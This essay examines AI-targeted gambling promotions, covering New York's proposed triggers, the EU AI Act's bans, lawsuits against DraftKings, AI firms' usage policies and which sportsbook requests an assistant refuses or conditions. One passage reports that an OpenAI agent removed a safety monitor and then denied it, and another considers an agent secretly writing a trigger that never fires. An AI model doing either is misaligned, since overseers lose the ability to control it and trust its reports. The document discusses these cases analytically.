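A customer who set off a trigger would first get information about responsible gambling tools, then have to watch a video. Finally, the sportsbook would suspend the account until the customer talked to its responsible gambling lead. It could close the account if the signs continued. The sportsbook would also have to keep a list of at-risk customers and stop advertising directly to them.

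Critics on the campaigning site say the money thresholds are far too high, and that a bettor can avoid them by switching sportsbooks. ProPublica's test supports the first point. Its reporter had a little over $20,000 to bet on two apps over ten weeks, so he would have struggled to reach $100,000 in deposits. Joe Early, the restaurant manager who lost more than $100,000, bet over a million dollars in two years. Spread evenly, that is about $125,000 every three months, an eighth of the betting threshold.

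The trigger for empty accounts probably has the opposite fault, flagging too many players who don't have gambling problems. In the European casino sample described earlier, 78% of sessions by people with gambling problems ended with less than €5 in the account, compared with 65% of other players' sessions. With two sessions a week at those rates, someone with a gambling problem would meet a €5 version of the rule in about 61% of weeks, and another player in about 42%. New York's $1 threshold would flag fewer people in both groups. Those error rates are tolerable if the rule prompts an email, but not if it suspends an account.

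The duty to stop advertising to flagged customers may matter more than the interventions. DraftKings says it already follows the New Jersey thresholds, yet it kept rewarding Early, so the triggers alone would change little at the company. Ohio has proposed a narrower version of the advertising duty that would limit when apps can send ads to people who have opted into responsible gaming tools. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) links the proposal to ProPublica's finding that promotions continued after its reporter had turned those tools on.

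British operators must already stop marketing and new bonuses when they identify strong indicators of harm. But each operator defines those indicators in its own procedures, so a company can comply while flagging almost no one.

### A loss-triggered bonus under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, and has applied since February 2025. Two of the bans could cover gambling offers:

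| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on the person | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Materially distorts the person's behavior |
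| Harm | Significant harm, either caused or reasonably likely | Significant harm, either caused or reasonably likely |

Both prohibitions apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or just its effect, so an operator can't avoid liability by saying it only wanted revenue. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a bettor in Dublin has lost €300 in an evening. At 11:40 p.m. a model sends them a €20 bonus bet that requires a €50 deposit, because it predicts that they will accept the offer now and wouldn't deposit without it.

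An uplift model estimates how much an offer changes a person's decision, so its prediction is good evidence of that effect. It is harder to prove that the technique is manipulative, because the bonus is visible, its terms may be clear, and only the reason for its timing is hidden. The Act's introductory recitals also state that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law aren't manipulative in themselves, and DraftKings similarly argues that its tools are ordinary marketing. An operator would probably defeat a manipulation claim unless its message also misled the customer, for example by implying that a win was due.

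The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies even without a manipulative technique, but having lost €300 isn't a disability or, for most people, a specific economic situation. The case would be much stronger if the bettor were deep in debt and the model had learned to pick out such people. Gambling disorder might count as a disability because it is a psychiatric diagnosis, but that argument is untested. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans include an example close to gambling, a game that uses AI to give children personalized, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. Adults would have to show some other vulnerability.

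The last condition for a ban is significant harm. At a 5% edge, staking the €50 deposit once costs €2.50 on average, and the bonus bet is worth more than that, so one offer does not cause significant harm. The recitals also cover harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator would need to look at a year of offers to the same person and the effect on their savings. A single loss-triggered bonus is therefore probably legal under Article 5, but a system that sends one every week to people in financial trouble may well be illegal.

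The Act also doesn't list gambling as a high-risk use, so a 2025 review is mistaken in treating gambling AI as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A betting system could still qualify in another way, for example if it inferred customers' emotions from their voices, because the annex covers emotion recognition from biometric data. But a model that ranks players by expected losses, or an assistant that writes parlays, doesn't qualify just because it is used for gambling.

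### What counts as AI

A rule against AI-tailored offers gives companies a reason to tailor offers without AI. In the hypothetical casino described earlier, an uplift model picked two of four players for a bonus, one who played mostly after payday and one who had stopped a month before. An analyst with a spreadsheet could write the same policy, sending $10 to anyone who plays mainly after payday or hasn't played for 30 days.

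The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. The analyst's written rule would fall outside the Act, though the same two players would get the same bonuses. Human hosts can also target players. A DraftKings representative invited Early three times to try the VIP program, and a ban on AI wouldn't stop that unless the representative had used software to choose whom to call.

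Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating how a customer's record affects the offers they get. A rule might ban bonuses that depend on a customer's past losses, deposits or breaks from gambling, whatever method the company uses to choose them. An inspector could test this by comparing the records of customers who did and didn't get a bonus. Such a rule would still let a bookmaker send basketball offers to basketball fans, and it wouldn't need revising whenever the technology changed.

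Leaving the word "AI" out of a gambling law might also help it in American courts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to block state regulation of AI. The order, which critics call unconstitutional, created a task force to challenge state laws. A state that limits bonuses of every kind is regulating gambling, as states have long done, so its law would seem less exposed to such a challenge. But a broader rule affects more of the industry's marketing and would meet more opposition.

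### Lawsuits and inquiries

Regulators without AI rules still control licenses. On October 15, the Louisiana Gaming Control Board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year license and gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the press reports, according to Pearson. In September, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey licensed operators about their use of AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). The survey could be more useful than questioning DraftKings, since little is known about how other operators choose who gets an offer.

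ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action in Boston over DraftKings' AI-targeted promotions. The company denies wrongdoing and defends its tools as ordinary marketing. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many, and a judge first has to agree that their claims have enough in common. DraftKings can argue that they don't, because its personalized promotions gave each customer different offers at different times. The plaintiffs can answer that the same formula scored every customer.

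Plaintiffs would also have to connect their losses to the offers, since many of them would have gambled anyway. DraftKings' own records could help. If its "elasticity" score measured uplift (how much an offer changes a customer's gambling), the company had already estimated the damage. A score that only predicted losses would be much weaker evidence.

The lawsuits that gamblers filed in March 2026 over microbets concern the product, so the plaintiffs don't have to show who received which offer. They will have trouble proving causation, because the existing surveys of microbettors can't establish it. The companies can also argue that they sell a legal product that a state regulator has approved. The plaintiffs who claim in a complaint against DraftKings and FanDuel that parlays are especially addictive face the same problem with causation and have less evidence.

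### Bettors who go elsewhere

The industry's main objection to tighter rules is that bettors will leave for companies that don't follow them. Opponents of a New York bill with betting caps and advertising limits argue that it would push bettors to New Jersey and Connecticut, according to Front Office Sports. Unlicensed websites are a bigger worry, because they may ignore self-exclusion and deposit limits. They are also easy to find. Chatbots recommended them in three quarters of replies in the Investigate Europe test.

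A marketing rule could do more harm than good if it drove enough bettors to unlicensed sites. Suppose customers who stay bet 10% less, while those who leave bet twice as much as before. Total betting falls as long as those who leave accounted for less than about 9% of the money staked before the rule. If customers who stay bet 39% less, the limit would be about 28%. The 39% figure comes from the Australian opt-out trial and is probably too high.

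That margin is less comfortable than it sounds, because a few people stake most of the money. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 customers, the 50 heaviest bettors staked 77% of it. If six of them moved to an unlicensed site, that would be enough to cancel the benefit of a 10% cut among everyone else. The heaviest bettors are also the customers an unlicensed operator would most want to attract.

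The objection that restrictions push people to other bookmakers is serious for rules that heavy bettors notice. A $5,000 limit or a suspended account stops someone in the middle of what they want to do. A ban on tailored offers is different, because someone who never gets the 11:40 p.m. bonus has no new reason to look for another bookmaker. Losing VIP perks might send some people elsewhere, so a ban that covered those perks could drive more bettors away.

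Operators also adapt to restrictions without losing their customers. Italy banned gambling advertising in 2018, and Inter Milan's shirts later carried the name Betsson.sport, a sports news brand owned by the gambling company Betsson. A ban on AI-written offers could likewise lead to more generic bonuses, more human hosts or more prominent parlays on everyone's home page. To detect this, a regulator would have to measure what customers stake and lose after the rule takes effect, including at sites it doesn't license. Bank records like those used in the British study of 6.5 million customers would show part of that, but not cryptocurrency payments.

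## What an assistant should refuse to build

Rules on tailored offers apply to the bookmaker but usually not to the company whose AI model wrote the code or the messages. That company decides for itself what its customers may do with the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such usage rules, and their rules on gambling differ widely.

### What the AI companies allow

OpenAI has the plainest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list "real money gambling" among forbidden uses, alongside weapons development and illicit goods. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, which could cover anything a sportsbook does with the model, including software that spots customers in trouble, or only taking and placing bets. OpenAI's customers also may not exploit people's vulnerabilities or classify people by their social behavior or personal traits. A problem-gambling score arguably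 classifies people this way as much as a bonus score does. OpenAI can grant specific partners an exception for uses that benefit society, so a harm-detection team could ask for one. Separately, OpenAI keeps online casinos and sportsbooks out of its shopping features.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't mention gambling, and Anthropic says its rules don't exclude any industry as such. The policy does forbid abusive practices that exploit people's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", and manipulative techniques that distort behavior by impairing decisions. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has similar wording but adds a condition of significant harm. A single bonus triggered by a customer's losses probably wouldn't meet that condition, so it is more likely to violate Anthropic's rules than the Act. Anthropic also bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical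 or safety reasons. A sportsbook could therefore use a model to detect a customer's distress and refer them to a specialist, but not to send them a bonus.

The same policy requires a qualified person to review the advice before a chatbot recommends a particular share to a customer. Oddly, the requirement covers investment products but not bets, so a chatbot needs no review to recommend a four-leg parlay with an expected loss of 17%.

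Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on gambling or on exploiting vulnerable people. It forbids illegal activity, deception and tracking people without their consent. A licensed bookmaker whose customers had accepted its terms could send them bonuses after losses without clearly breaking any of these rules.

Two of the companies also publish how they want their models to behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares that version with the one from October 2026 and finds these red lines unchanged. OpenAI organized the new version around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include minimizing harm, which involves accounting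 for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A bet timed to a losing streak seems unlikely to do that. But Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

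Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Personalized wagers are a difficult case because the product is legal, the client is licensed, and the harm falls on a minority of customers.

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but supports firm rules where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation. The last reason applies here, since an operator whose request is refused has an incentive to keep rephrasing it until the assistant accepts.

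None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. ChatGPT listed ten blacklisted casinos for Investigate Europe's reporters, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec.

### Three tests

An assistant that works for a sportsbook needs a more specific rule than "don't manipulate". Gambling-harm research suggests three questions to ask about any system it helps build.

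The first test is whether the system counts customers' losses as success. Every bookmaker makes money from losses, so the test applies only to the metric used to train the model or decide which version to keep. Betting volume also fails, because the expected loss is the amount staked times the house edge. The reasoning is solid, because a metric with no term for harm counts lost rent money the same as lost spare money. The former DraftKings analyst's account is good evidence that at least one company has scored customers in roughly this way. Nobody has measured how much extra harm results.

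The second test is whether the system responds to signs of impaired control by encouraging more betting. These signs include repeated deposits in one evening, cancelled withdrawals, a quick return after a loss, and messages like "I need the rent back by Friday". Each sign is weak evidence about any one person, but enough to justify withholding an offer, which is all this test requires.

Suppose 100 customers have just lost, and ten of them tend to chase their losses. A prompt leads 5% of the other ninety and 40% of the ten to bet. That is 4.5 bets from the ninety and 4 from the ten, so a tenth of the customers place 47% of the bets. A system that learns from responses would then prompt the ten more often. These response rates are invented. No published study has measured the real ones, which is the main gap in the case for this test.

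The third question is whether the customer can see the targeting and turn it off. Disclosure seems to do little, since tailored political ads kept their persuasive advantage even when people were warned about them. The Australian randomized trial supports letting customers turn targeting off, but it probably overstated the effect, and few customers use optional tools. The argument for this test is therefore mainly about consent, and an off switch doesn't make up for failing either of the other two tests.

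The three usage policies cover these tests unevenly:

| What the test catches | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating losses as success | Only through the general ban on gambling | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Acting on impaired control | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban on exploiting people, for example through their economic situation | No specific rule |
| Hidden targeting | Ban on profiling by behavior or traits | Ban on tracking people's online activity without consent | Ban on tracking people without consent |

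The best-documented practice, a model that scores customers by what they will lose, is the one the policies address least directly.

### Requests to refuse

When a licensed sportsbook uses an assistant whose maker accepts gambling clients, the assistant should decline four likely requests because each badly fails the first or second test.

An assistant should not rank customers by expected loss to decide who gets offers if nothing excludes people at risk. In the invented casino, dropping every customer that the detection system flags would cut the bonus list from 100 people to 58, but 9 of those (16%) would have a gambling problem, which is still three times the share among all players. So the assistant should ask for the exclusion and also suggest ranking by something other than loss. Other uses of the calculation are harmless. A finance team needs it to forecast revenue, and a safety team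 could compare the predicted loss with what a customer can afford.

Betting prompts triggered by losing streaks fail the second test by design. The assistant can offer to build a message with the same trigger that reports the evening's total and offers a break.

Inferring loneliness or debt to time offers is the clearest of the four things to refuse, even though no study has tested offers timed this way. A bookmaker can learn from customers' bets that they like basketball. The inference adds only knowledge of when customers are least able to say no, which they never agreed to supply. Anthropic's rules on emotions and economic situation seem to forbid this outright.

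The assistant should also refuse to write campaigns to win back people who have self-excluded. Self-exclusion is an instruction to the operator, and no argument about what customers want can override it. The assistant can help with ordinary campaigns to lapsed customers, some of whom also stopped on purpose, if it first writes a filter that removes everyone who has self-excluded or taken a formal break.

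### Requests to help with

An assistant should help fully with harm detection, including dull tasks such as matching a misspelled name to an exclusion list. The operator should keep the risk scores away from its marketing system. It should also tell customers about the scoring, since Anthropic bars scoring people on their social behavior without notice or consent but allows analysis they have agreed to.

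Operators can easily show the house edge because they already have the payout and an estimate of the chance of winning, but bettors would find it nearly impossible to work out themselves. If a same-game parlay pays 8 times the stake and the operator's pricing model gives it a 10% chance, the bettor gets back 80 cents on the dollar on average, so a $20 bet costs an average of $4. Displaying this may not change behavior much, since showing bettors their own past results did not, but it would tell them the price of the bet, which they otherwise lack.

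Deposit limits are worth building, though few people choose tight ones. If a developer simply asks for them, an assistant can suggest that the app ask each new customer to pick a limit, apply reductions at once, and delay increases by a day so that customers can sleep on a losing streak before depositing more.

### Requests that need conditions

Most of what a sportsbook wants falls between these groups. In these cases the assistant should help, but it should build the condition into the work instead of adding a warning at the end.

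| Request | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General bet recommender | Rank by sports and teams the person follows, leave out recent losses and deposits, and keep the average house edge no higher than on the standard page | A ranking by what people click can move customers to costlier bets |
| Notification text | Send before an event, never after a loss; no claim that a win is due; a one-tap way to stop; nothing to flagged customers | The same sentence can be harmless at noon and harmful at 11:40 p.m. |
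| Parlay builder | Show the expected cost next to the payout, leave the stake blank, and refuse to build a bet to recover a loss | The edge compounds and the bettor can't see it |
| Betting chatbot's instructions | Stop suggesting bets once a customer mentions a gambling problem, debt or winning money back; state who owns the chatbot | Chatbots have lost track of such disclosures between one question and the next |

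The limit on the average edge is easy to check. Suppose the standard page shows nine single bets with a 4.5% edge and one four-leg parlay with a 17% edge, for an average of 5.75%. A personalized page with six of those singles and four such parlays averages 9.5%, so it exceeds the limit even if every bet on it suits the customer.

The parlay builder could also show the expected loss if the customer split the same stake into single bets. A $20 parlay on four even-chance legs loses $3.40 on average, while four $5 single bets on the same legs lose 91 cents in total. Some customers will still want the parlay for the chance of a large win, and that is their choice.

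Written instructions alone are not enough for the chatbot, so the team should check over many trial conversations that it stops offering bets when a user mentions debt. The team should also keep the chatbot's instructions out of any live test that picks the version with the highest stakes, or the test will undo them.

### A bet after every loss

A product manager at a sportsbook asks an assistant for an agent that watches for lost bets. Within a minute of each one, the agent should write the customer a new bet on a sport they like, sized to win the money back. The manager describes it as a consolation feature. A good reply might read:

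An assistant should refuse to build a feature that sends people a bet because they have just lost. Most people slow down after a loss, but those who bet again a minute later include many who are trying to get even, so an agent that learns from replies would end up writing mainly to them. Sizing the bet to recover the loss makes this worse, because every further loss calls for a bigger stake. If the operator wants to bring customers back for the next game, the assistant can help build an agent that sends one message before a match with a team the customer follows, at a time the customer picks. The agent should not see recent results or balances, and it should skip anyone on the operator's at-risk or self-exclusion lists, so the at-risk lookup should be built first. After a loss, the app could show the total for the session and a button to stop for the night.

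The reply specifies exactly which part the assistant won't build and gives a reason the manager can check against the company's own records. It doesn't accuse anyone of preying on addicts, which would probably be unfair to someone who thought of the feature as a kindness.

The manager may propose changes. Limiting the agent to customers who aren't flagged would still leave the trigger in place, and a detector with 70% sensitivity would miss three in ten of the people it should protect. Letting customers opt in to offers after a loss is better in principle, but people who chase losses would be among the most likely to sign up. If the manager drops the trigger and keeps the messages before matches, the assistant should build that version and say that it will probably earn less.

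### The same system in pieces

Few teams would describe the whole system in one request. A coding agent, which writes and runs software with access to a company's files, is more likely to get a list of small tasks:

| Task | Ordinary use | Use in this system |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate each customer's net result for the session | Account statements | Detects the loss |
| Send a phone notification when an event occurs | "Your withdrawal has arrived" | Delivers the bet |
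| Draft a bet suggestion from a customer's history | A general recommender | Writes the bet |
| Set the event to "session result below −$50", with a 60-second delay | A reminder to take a break | Connects the loss to the bet |

An agent that refused the second task would be useless to most teams that want event-triggered notifications. If five of every 1,000 such teams are building loss-triggered bets, refusing them all blocks 995 harmless projects. By the fourth task, the agent can see that the event is a loss and the message is a bet. Very few harmless projects combine the two, so the agent should stop and ask.

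This only works if the agent checks what its code connects to. It often can, because the ticket titles, settings and neighboring functions are in the same repository. Before it adds a trigger that depends on a customer's money, it should read the function the trigger calls, as a careful engineer would.

Agents also hand tasks to other agents. Mowshowitz reports a new note in OpenAI's Model Spec that the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. Under that rule, a lead agent that sees the whole plan can't pass the fourth task to a helper that sees only a threshold and a delay. Anthropic makes its customers responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, and *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* includes monitoring people's online behavior without notice or consent among its examples of forbidden uses.

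An agent that finds the problem halfway through should say so, decline to build the connecting step and leave the rest of the code working. If it secretly wrote a trigger that never fires, it would prevent the harm once but give people reason to distrust all its other work. Constantin mentions that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, so hidden behavior by agents is a practical concern.

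If separate contractors build the four pieces, no agent may see all of them, and the assistant can't fix that through its own behavior. The company that runs the model may be able to spot the pattern across an account. Otherwise, regulators would have to deal with the problem.

### Legal products and adult choices

Licensed sportsbooks operate where gambling is legal, and legislators, unlike AI companies, answer to voters. OpenAI made a related argument in March 2026, writing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's constitution, as quoted by The Decoder, similarly says that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

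This is a good argument for helping a bettor. An adult who asks for a four-leg parlay should get one, with its price. The argument also supports helping an operator with a recommender. It is much weaker for the loss-triggered agent, because the product manager is asking for it and the customers who would receive the bets haven't asked for anything. Declining to build the trigger leaves every customer as free to bet as before.

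OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That may be true of a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, but competition hurts a product only when its users leave, and people who can't stop betting are the least likely to leave.

The hardest case is a bettor who tells a general assistant that they want to win back the rent, which is due Friday. The October Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model's role is to raise what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. On that view, an assistant should point out that the bettor will most likely end up with even less money for rent, and might then still build the bet. Declining would override an adult's choice, though one made under pressure, and reasonable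 people will disagree about whether the assistant should do so. A gambling operator's chatbot is an easier case, because the operator profits from the bet and can't claim to be deferring to the customer out of respect.

### Someone else will build it

DraftKings did not need a generative assistant to test its bonus model in 2023, and a large sportsbook can respond to a refusal by writing the code itself or trying another model. Refusing will therefore stop few large sportsbooks from building such products, but it may matter more to small operators without data scientists.

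The better form of this objection is that the assistant could do more good by helping and adding safeguards. Suppose 100 operators ask for the loss-triggered agent, and an exclusion list removes 70% of the harm if the operator keeps it in place. If the assistant refuses, 90 build the agent anyway and 18 of those add the exclusion themselves. If one unprotected agent does 1 unit of harm, the total is 72 + 18 × 0.3, or 77.4 units. If the assistant helps all 100, the total is lower only if at least 33 of them keep the exclusion after launch. Helping would therefore have to raise the share of agents with a working exclusion from a fifth to about a third.

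That is possible, and nobody knows the real numbers. But the assistant can't control the code once it is delivered, and the exclusion costs the operator money every week it stays in place. The calculation also leaves out the alternative offered with the refusal in the example, which some of the operators would take.

Part of the objection concerns responsibility more than results. An engineer who designs a tool to target people while they are chasing losses is partly responsible for what it does, even if a colleague would otherwise have designed it. Whether an AI model can be complicit in the same way is disputed, but the company that decides how the model responds can be. The company's decision also works more like an industry standard than one engineer's refusal does, because it applies to every operator that uses the model.

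### What an assistant can't check

A product manager can say that every customer has passed an affordability check, and the assistant can't verify this. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 Spec that a model working through a developer's software can't even know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

One reason to choose refusals that don't depend on context is that they leave the assistant little to verify. Offering a bet in response to a customer's losing streak is a bad idea whatever license the operator holds and whoever its customers are. When a request is acceptable only under certain conditions, the assistant can put the check in the code. Instead of accepting a promise that the campaign will skip people at risk, it can write a function that looks up each customer on the exclusion list and sends nothing if the customer is listed or the lookup fails. Someone could delete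 that function later, but they would have to do it deliberately, and the change would appear in the company's records.

Whether an assistant should help with some legitimate requests depends on who is asking. Researchers running the missing experiment on AI-generated wagers might need an assistant that tries to get people to raise their stakes. A general assistant could help them build a version with play money and capped bets, which would answer part of the question and be of little use to a casino. To help with the rest of the research, AI companies need some way to check credentials. Anthropic already adjusts safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar program could cover gambling research.

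### Refusing too much

An assistant that refused requests containing words such as "problem gambler", "losses" and "self-excluded" would mostly block protective work, because those words are common in specifications for harm-detection systems and rare in marketing plans. A marketing plan for the same customers would use terms such as "re-engagement" and "elastic players". A request to list everyone who deposited three times tonight could serve either purpose, and the assistant can usually find out which by asking what will happen to the people on the list.

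An assistant can also do harm by wrongly refusing to help a team predict gambling problems. DraftKings employees say the company shelved attempts to do so, and a team in that position would already be short of support. The bonus model would still run every Monday if the assistant refused to help.

### The case for no help at all

Some people would refuse the whole list, including the protective items. Most of a sportsbook's revenue comes from a small share of its customers, so a better recommender or a smoother parlay builder mostly earns money from the people most likely to be in trouble. An assistant that writes protective messages can also make the business look safer than it is. DraftKings sent Joe Early nearly 300 responsible-gambling messages while it rewarded him for betting, and a company can cite such messages to a regulator. Allowing some features under conditions depends on the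 operator's good faith, and a flat rule is harder to argue with. OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling roughly matches this position.

The argument is strongest against the conditional requests, especially the parlay builder. A parlay builder sells the bets with the highest margins even when it displays their price, and bettors who believe they will break even may ignore that price. If an AI company declined to help with parlay builders, nobody except the operator would lose much of value.

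The case for refusal is much weaker for harm detection, exclusion lists and price displays. An operator might use such a tool as cover, but a customer who gets fewer offers because of it still benefits, and most gamblers are not in trouble. A company could keep a ban like OpenAI's and publish a standing exception for those three uses, so that a two-person team building an exclusion list wouldn't have to negotiate approval as a special partner.
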